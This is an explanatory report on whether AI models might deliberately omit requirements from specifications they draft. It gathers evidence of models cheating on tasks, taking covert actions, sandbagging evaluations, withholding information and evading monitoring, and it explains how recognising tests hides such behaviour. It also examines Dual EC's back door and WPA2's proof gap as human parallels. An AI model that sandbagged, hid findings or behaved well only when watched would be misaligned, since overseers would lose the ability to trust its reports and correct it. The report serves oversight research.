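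METR's *Frontier Risk Report* found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. It attributes the cheating to training that rewards outcomes instead of honest effort. Such training could make weak specifications common even if no model plans to exploit them.

### Underperformance and selective reporting

The closest published measurement of withholding comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming. In September 2025 they reported how often models took covert actions, including deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of tests and o4-mini in 8.7%. After training against this behaviour, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the training taught models to quote and apply written principles in their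 reasoning, including no covert actions and no deception.

The tests were designed to tempt the models, so the 13% figure does not estimate behavior in ordinary use. Both models are also now old. In one test, o3 read that a high score in chemistry would prevent its deployment and then answered some questions wrongly on purpose. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. As in deliberate omission, the model gives less than it could because it expects to benefit later.

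In another case, described in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic gave the model a search tool and planted fake results that the user would not see. In some instances, the model left information about Anthropic out of its answer. It might have done so because it reasonably distrusted the results, but the user had no way of knowing that it had found anything.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the more recent Claude Opus 5 reports a review of more than a million training transcripts. In a surprising number of cases, the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on internally. Giving a different answer resembles withholding because the reader never saw the model's conclusion, though the model may only have been guessing what a grader wanted. Monitoring of Anthropic's internal use found no sandbagging. In fewer than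 0.01% of the responses covered, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish the user's task.

GPT-6 Astra is better able to withhold information than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also appears to behave better. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It was also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. The simplest explanation is that Astra behaves better. But a model that reveals less in its reasoning might also receive fewer flags for the same behaviour, so the improvement is probably somewhat less certain than the comparison suggests.

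The latest claims about Anthropic's models are similarly favourable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit. The company has also broadened its alignment testing to cover impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, though it acknowledges that this testing still has limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. METR (2026) evaluated the model's effect on AI research before release but explicitly did not assess its alignment, so its evaluation adds no independent evidence on whether the model withholds information.

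### The sceptical reading

A sceptic can explain nearly all of this evidence without assuming that models scheme. Models cheat to finish the task in front of them, and they write weak specifications because good ones are difficult to write. In the transcripts METR examined, the agents' stated reason for tampering was always to fool the automated scorer, never a human. None of the cases above involves a model that left a gap in a specification in order to use it later.

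Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that it is very unlikely that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting its behaviour across contexts, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models and with training processes deliberately designed to produce misalignment. If this is right, the prior probability that a drafter is hostile may be very small, and most missing properties are left out by mistake.

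Models sometimes report omissions too. Before publishing its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5, a closely related model, to compare a draft with internal discussions and check whether the draft left out important concerns. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when directing other agents, and that it understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. However, Mythos 5 had access to the internal records, and nothing suggests that it stood to gain from not reporting the gaps.

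The sceptic is probably right that most gaps in current specifications are ordinary mistakes. The absence of a documented plan is weaker evidence against deliberate omission, because a successful deliberate omission would also look like an ordinary mistake, and few people would investigate the drafter's motives.

### What behavioural tests cannot show

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. In the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being tested, so part of the improvement after training may reflect this awareness. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, not all of it expressed in words. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Opus 5 mentioned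 it less often than several other recent models, but analysis of its internal activity still found unexpressed awareness of graders. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model recognises a test with probability *a*, never omits a property on purpose when it does, and otherwise does so with probability *p*. The rate of deliberate omission in tests is then

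*p* × (1 − *a*).

If a tester runs 100 independent tests and finds no deliberate omission, the rate in tests is below about 3% with 95% confidence. The upper limit on *p*, the rate in real work, is then about 3% divided by 1 − *a*.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper limit on deliberate omission in real work |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 97% | 100% |

A model that recognises nearly every test can pass them all, so the results provide almost no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that testers can tell deliberate omissions from honest ones, which they rarely can.

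Instructing the model to omit something avoids the second problem, because the tester knows the motive. If Astra can underperform undetected when testers push it to evade monitoring, an overseer should not rely on noticing sandbagging. But the result does not show how often Astra would underperform without being pushed. Similarly, instructing a drafter to omit property (5) would test how well it can write a convincing draft without that property, but not how inclined it is to omit the property when no one tells it to.

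Requests for specifications are common, so a tester could hide one among real requests more easily than most tests of scheming. To give the model a motive for omitting property (5), the tester could add a second task that needs the service to pay twice, but this would make the request look unusual. Without that task, the request looks ordinary, but the test can catch only a model that already has a hidden goal that the omission would serve.

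## Published specifications that lacked a decisive property

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and helps protect government systems, has been accused of leaving a gap in the specification for Dual EC DRBG so that it could exploit the gap later. Dual EC DRBG is a method of generating random numbers that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made part of a standard in 2006. NSA knew far more than NIST about the mathematics involved, so this is the closest human parallel to an expert model that drafts a specification for less expert reviewers. The US government has never officially admitted the alleged intent.

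### Two constants and a missing requirement

Encryption needs secret keys, which computers make with a random number generator. The generator holds a secret number called its state. At each step it computes an output from the state and then replaces the state. Anyone who learns the state can compute the later outputs. Some outputs are public, because a browser and a secure website start a connection by exchanging unencrypted random numbers. They then use further random numbers as secrets, so a good generator must make it infeasible to work out the state from a public output.

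Dual EC relies on two constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is infeasible. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen explain in *Dual EC* (2015) how this leads to a back door. If the state is *s*, the generator takes its output from *sQ* and its next state from *sP*. Anyone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can multiply the output point by *d* to get the next state, since *d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ* = *sP*.

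The same trick works with small numbers if powers replace multiples and every result is the remainder after division by 23. Let *Q* be 5 and *P* be 10. If the state is 7, the output is 17 (the remainder of 5^7) and the next state is 14 (the remainder of 10^7). An observer sees only the output. But 5^3 has remainder 10, so an observer who knows the number 3 can compute the next state from the output, because 17^3 has remainder 14. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 3 by trial. Nobody is known to be able to find the corresponding number, *d*, on the real curve, but whoever chooses the constants can pick *d* first and compute *P* or *Q* from it.

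The real generator also discards 16 bits of each output, which only means that the attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities.

A number *d* exists for any usable pair of constants, so a standard can't forbid *d* but can require that nobody knows it. The usual way is to derive the constants from a published seed by a public one-way procedure, so that nobody can choose *d* first and work backwards to the constants. NIST's standard did not require this for the constants it recommended.

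Running the generator would not have exposed the omission, because a generator with compromised constants looks the same as one with safe constants to anyone who doesn't know *d*. To find it, a reviewer had to ask where the constants came from.

### Who raised doubts, and when

Several people did ask. The work had begun in X9, a standards committee for the banking industry, and by August 2003 the United States had sent the draft, with the same constants, to the international standards body ISO. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer and one of the standard's two listed authors, joined the project that year. Kelsey later pointed out in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the public had no access to X9 documents and that it was hard to get feedback from academics.

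In October 2004 Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, and asked where *Q* came from. Johnson answered that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that one could generate *Q* in a different, standard way, but that NSA had vetoed the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The private key Johnson described is the secret that opens the back door. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he hadn't seen at the time why this mattered.

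By January 2005 Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, had described the back door and several ways to avoid it in a patent application. They took part in the X9 discussions but apparently did not report the problem there. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to the committee in 2005, according to Kelsey. The NSA replied that it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted devices already using them to remain eligible for government certification, and that other users could reasonably generate their own.

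In the disclosure games described earlier, a cautious receiver treats a missing proof as bad news. NIST asked a question that an honest drafter might have answered with a seed and a short calculation, but accepted an assurance instead. If NSA had generated the constants honestly without keeping a seed, it could not have proved that, but NIST could still have replaced the constants.

As a compromise, NIST added an appendix that let users generate their own constants if they could show that these were verifiably random. The appendix also advised against doing so, and products needed the original constants to pass certification. The standard therefore contained the decisive requirement but did not apply it to NSA's constants. A reviewer who checked only whether the standard mentioned verifiable constants could have missed this exception.

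In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the generator's outputs were measurably biased, and in May Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved on his attack. The obvious fix was to output fewer bits at each step, which would also have made the back door impractical to use, though neither paper mentioned a back door. NSA argued that the fix was unnecessary, and NIST agreed and published the standard in June 2006 without correcting the bias.

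A month later, Certicom's patent application became public. It clearly described the attack, but hardly anyone noticed the application until December 2013. Brown later said he had wanted the possibility to be publicly known, "at first quietly".

In March 2007 NIST revised the algorithm. Under the 2006 version, a user could mix fresh data into the state before each request, which often stopped the attack. The revision added a step that made the attack work again, as long as the attacker could guess the fresh data. The official reason for the step was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. It does provide that protection, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have done the same without helping an attacker. An overseer who has checked a specification therefore has reason to check each revision for new gaps.

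Dan Shumow and Ferguson drew public attention to the problem in August 2007, in a short talk at the Crypto conference. They showed that whoever had generated the constants could take one output and predict all the later ones. They could not show that anybody had done so, because they didn't know *d*. In reply to a critical article that November, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm.

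More than 50 certified products included Dual EC at a time when most academic cryptographers considered it dead. It was also the default generator in BSAFE, a widely used library from RSA Security. One certified library, a version of OpenSSL, failed its own self-test whenever someone enabled Dual EC, so certification had not even established that the algorithm ran.

### Disclosure and demonstration

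On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported that documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to influence standards and commercial products so that the agency could exploit them. The *New York Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness Shumow and Ferguson found. Within five days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual EC. It removed the algorithm from its draft standard in April 2014 and published the final revision without it in 2015.

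Nobody has published the real *d*, but in April 2014 Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and others posted work showing what someone who knew it could do. They replaced the constants in four software libraries with a pair whose relation they knew, then attacked ordinary encrypted web connections. On a small cluster of 16 processors, the attack on one version of BSAFE took less than three seconds at worst, and the hardest case for Microsoft's library took about three hours. They had to fix OpenSSL's bug before attacking it, and it was sometimes much harder to attack because it mixed in extra data.

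An overseer who suspects a constant but can't prove that anyone holds its secret can use this test to show, without the drafter's cooperation, that a compromised version of the system can meet the specification. The test would have been possible in 2005. NIST might have found the result harder to set aside than a warning that a back door was possible, although it already understood that warning and chose to rely on its trust in NSA.

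### What the outside review concluded

NIST asked for an outside review, and seven experts from universities, industry and a standards organisation each wrote their own report. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), from NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, contains these reports and the committee's recommendations.

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave the most detailed account of what went wrong. He said that NIST had nobody on staff with expertise in elliptic curves when the standard was being developed. Its employees had little time, spent most of it on the algorithms they understood, and deferred to NSA on Dual EC. NIST later released draft notes that support this account. In a passage on Dual EC's security, Kelsey wrote that he was "really blowing smoke here" and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks.

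NIST's staff told the reviewers that they had asked the wrong question, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" A better question would have been whether to standardise any algorithm that might contain one.

The difference matters whenever the drafter is more expert than the overseer. To answer the first question, NIST had to judge NSA's character and intentions, and it had little evidence about either. The second question was about the text and the mathematics, and NIST could have answered it from what Ferguson told the committee in 2005, without accusing anybody.

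Felten added that the decision would have been a mistake even if NIST had known that NSA was honest, because the mere appearance of a back door discouraged people from adopting the standard. He also said NIST could have chosen new constants at a public ceremony, or passed each output through a one-way function so that nobody could work back to the state even with *d*. The one-way function would also protect users from anyone else who supplies constants, including a software vendor.

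NSA's main argument for its own constants was that existing products already used them. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven, considered this argument very weak. Two computers don't need the same random number generator to communicate, so NIST could have allowed other constants without breaking any existing product or its certification.

The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and bring in outside experts. NIST could still seek NSA's advice, but had to be able to assess it and "reject it when warranted". Ron Rivest of MIT suggested an initial goal of about 40 cryptographers. Ellen Richey, a risk executive at Visa, suggested steps that don't depend on matching the drafter's expertise. NIST would record what each party with a conflict of interest contributes, have someone independent review it, and possibly exclude that party from the final decision on it.

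The review warrants some caution because it took about two months, no one from NSA attended, and the reviewers relied largely on NIST's own reconstruction of events. Preneel wrote that the reviewers had too little information to decide whether NIST was complicit. Felten believed that NIST had acted in good faith.

### What is known about intent

The reviewers also differed on whether NSA had created a back door. Felten thought it highly likely, and Rivest thought it almost certain. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, who stressed that he was not a cryptographer, saw no clear signs in NIST's account that either agency had deliberately undermined the algorithm. Kelsey (2015) said only that the news stories suggested an intentional back door. Project Bullrun, the website where Bernstein and colleagues collect documents on the affair, explicitly leaves the question open.

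Several pieces of evidence together suggest that NSA intended the back door. NSA was in a position to know *d*, and it had certainly heard of the attack by 2005. It told Johnson not to discuss a safer way of choosing *Q*, and it opposed a repair that would have closed the back door. Reuters reported in December 2013 that NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

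Richard George, a former technical director at NSA, gave a different account in May 2014. He said the agency had wanted the algorithm in the standard for its own use, had expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and had been content for others to pick their own constants. His account does not explain the ban on certifying other constants, or the payment that Reuters reported. He also said that nobody had yet demonstrated the attack in practice with constants they had generated themselves, but researchers had posted such a demonstration the month before.

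The closest thing to an official statement came from Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2015. He called it regrettable that the agency kept supporting Dual EC after researchers found that it could contain a trapdoor, but he did not say that it did.

An expert's unexplained choice can be benign. In the 1970s the NSA helped change some tables in DES, an encryption standard based on an IBM design, and outsiders suspected for years that the new tables hid a weakness. Cryptographers eventually worked out that the changes protected DES against an attack that wasn't publicly known when they were made. But the NSA also pushed for a shorter key, which weakened the cipher. An overseer in the 1970s could not have told from the standard's text which change helped users and which harmed them.

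If the accusation is right, Dual EC meets all four conditions for a deliberate omission to benefit the drafter. NSA would have known which requirement was missing and how to exploit the gap, judged correctly that the overseer would not pursue the matter, and later had encrypted traffic to use the exploit on. It would have been only half right about the reviewers, since several people noticed the gap before publication, but the gap survived because they did not control the decision.

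### A Wi-Fi proof that did not mention installation

Unintentional omissions can last at least as long. WPA2, the security protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks for over a decade, dates from 2004. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford published a proof that this exchange keeps the key secret and lets each device verify the other's identity.

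In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that an attacker could nevertheless read some of the traffic. The phone installs the key after receiving the third message. If the access point gets no reply, it sends that message again, and the standard required the phone to accept the repeat. Many devices then installed the same key a second time, resetting the counter that makes each packet's encryption different. An attacker could cause this by blocking the phone's reply. The phone would then encrypt two packets in the same way, and someone who knew the contents of one could work out the other.

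Vanhoef and Piessens point out that the attack does not contradict the proof, because the attacker never learns the key and both sides still know whom they are talking to. The proof did not cover when, or how often, a device installs the agreed key. The missing property, that a device never installs the same key twice, closely resembles the payment service's rule against executing a request twice.

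Apple's phones and Microsoft's Windows largely escaped the main attack because, contrary to the standard, they refused the repeated message. A reviewer who tested devices against the standard would have counted that refusal as a fault.

Vanhoef has said that he found the flaw while rereading some networking code to put off work on another paper. He wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice, and then confirmed the flaw by making real devices misbehave. He noticed the gap by reading code rather than the standard or the proof, because in the code, installing the key was a concrete action that he could imagine happening again. The list of proved properties did not mention installation, so it had nothing to prompt the question.

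### Faults in verified systems

Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy investigated how often the specification is to blame when something goes wrong in a verified system in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They reviewed the code and ran tests on three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 faults. Each system runs across several machines and comes with a machine-checked proof.

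| Where the fault lay | Number of faults |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, files and other software | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

They found no errors in the verified protocols, which is good evidence that the proofs worked as claimed. The faults were in the proofs' assumptions.

One of the three specification faults was in a component of IronFleet, whose specification did not require the system to execute each client request only once. The code did recognise repeated requests, so users were safe, but the proof would still have succeeded if a programmer had removed that safeguard. No test of the running system could reveal such a gap, because the system behaves correctly. Someone has to read the specification, or remove the safeguard on purpose and see whether the proof still succeeds.

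Three faults out of sixteen is too small a sample to give a reliable rate, and the true rate may be higher. Testing finds crashes and wrong answers in connecting code fairly easily, but it does not find a requirement missing from the specification if the code happens to meet it anyway. The systems were also research prototypes, whose developers may have spent less effort on the connecting code than a company would.

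A recent dispute about libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, offers only limited evidence about incomplete specifications. In November 2025 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that the library gave different results for the same inputs on different machines. The cause was a mistake in code that stands in for a processor instruction on machines that lack it, so this fault belongs with the eleven in connecting code. Still, comparing two machines' outputs detected an error that the library's proofs had not ruled out. Early in 2026 Nadim Kobeissi published a broader criticism that included claims of wrong specifications, but a wrong specification is a different fault from an incomplete one. Kobeissi also has an interest in the outcome, because his firm sells cryptographic reviews.

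### Properties agreed before the work begins

Buyers of computer chips face a problem much like NIST's. They often license parts of a design from other companies and worry that a supplier may have hidden a malicious circuit. In *Proof-Carrying Hardware Intellectual Property* (2012), Eric Love, Yier Jin and Yiorgos Makris proposed that the buyer and the supplier first agree on a list of security properties, written in formal logic. The supplier then delivers the design with a proof that it has those properties, and the buyer's software checks the proof automatically. The buyer doesn't have to trust the supplier or be able to write such a proof.

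If the list of required properties is fixed before the design arrives, the supplier can't quietly drop one that turns out to be inconvenient. If NIST and NSA had agreed at the start that every constant in the standard must come with a demonstration that it was verifiably random, NSA's original constants would have failed without any argument about NSA's motives.

The arrangement does not make the list of properties complete. Love, Jin and Makris describe the properties as boundaries of trusted operation that need not specify everything the circuit does, so a malicious circuit can still operate within them. A supplier that knows more than the buyer could also steer the negotiation away from a property it wants to avoid. The researchers demonstrated the arrangement with a simple purchase involving two small alternative circuits. They invented both the buyer and the supplier, so the demonstration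 provides no evidence of how well real buyers choose properties.

### How the gaps came to light

The three real omissions differ a good deal in how long they lasted.

| Case | Time until someone found the gap | Who found it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual EC | Under two years, from the 2003 draft to January 2005 | Cryptographers at Certicom, and separately at Microsoft | Analysing the algorithm |
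| WPA2 | 13 years, from 2004 to 2017 | A university researcher | Reading code, then attacking real devices |
| IronFleet | About two years, from 2015 to 2017 | Researchers at another institution | Reviewing and testing the system |

Nobody on the list had written the part that contained the gap. Reading played a larger role than one might expect if bad behaviours are easier to find than missing properties. But these readers were experts who asked what an algorithm or a program would allow, which is already a search for a bad behaviour. In the WPA2 case, a working attack persuaded everyone else, and vendors had patches ready within months.

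More than eight years passed between the discovery of the gap in Dual EC and NIST's advice to stop using the algorithm. The mathematical objection was the same in 2013 as in 2005. NIST changed its mind because of a leak about the drafter, and an overseer of an AI model should not count on a similar leak.

These cases are also a biased sample, because a gap that nobody has found leaves no record. Suppose people find a tenth of the remaining gaps each year. After ten years they will have found about 65%, and those will have lasted less than five years on average. The average for all the gaps, including those still hidden, would be ten years. Anyone judging from the record alone would think gaps are found about twice as fast as they are.

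Deliberate gaps are probably even more under-represented, because the drafter has a reason to choose one that is hard to notice and not to disclose it. NIST's standard elliptic curves for digital signatures may or may not be an example. The NSA supplied the random-looking seeds used to generate the curves and has never explained how it chose them. Felten calculated that if one in a million apparently strong curves had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency would have had to try about a million seeds to find a weak curve. There is no evidence that it did, and according to Preneel, most experts think the curves are sound.
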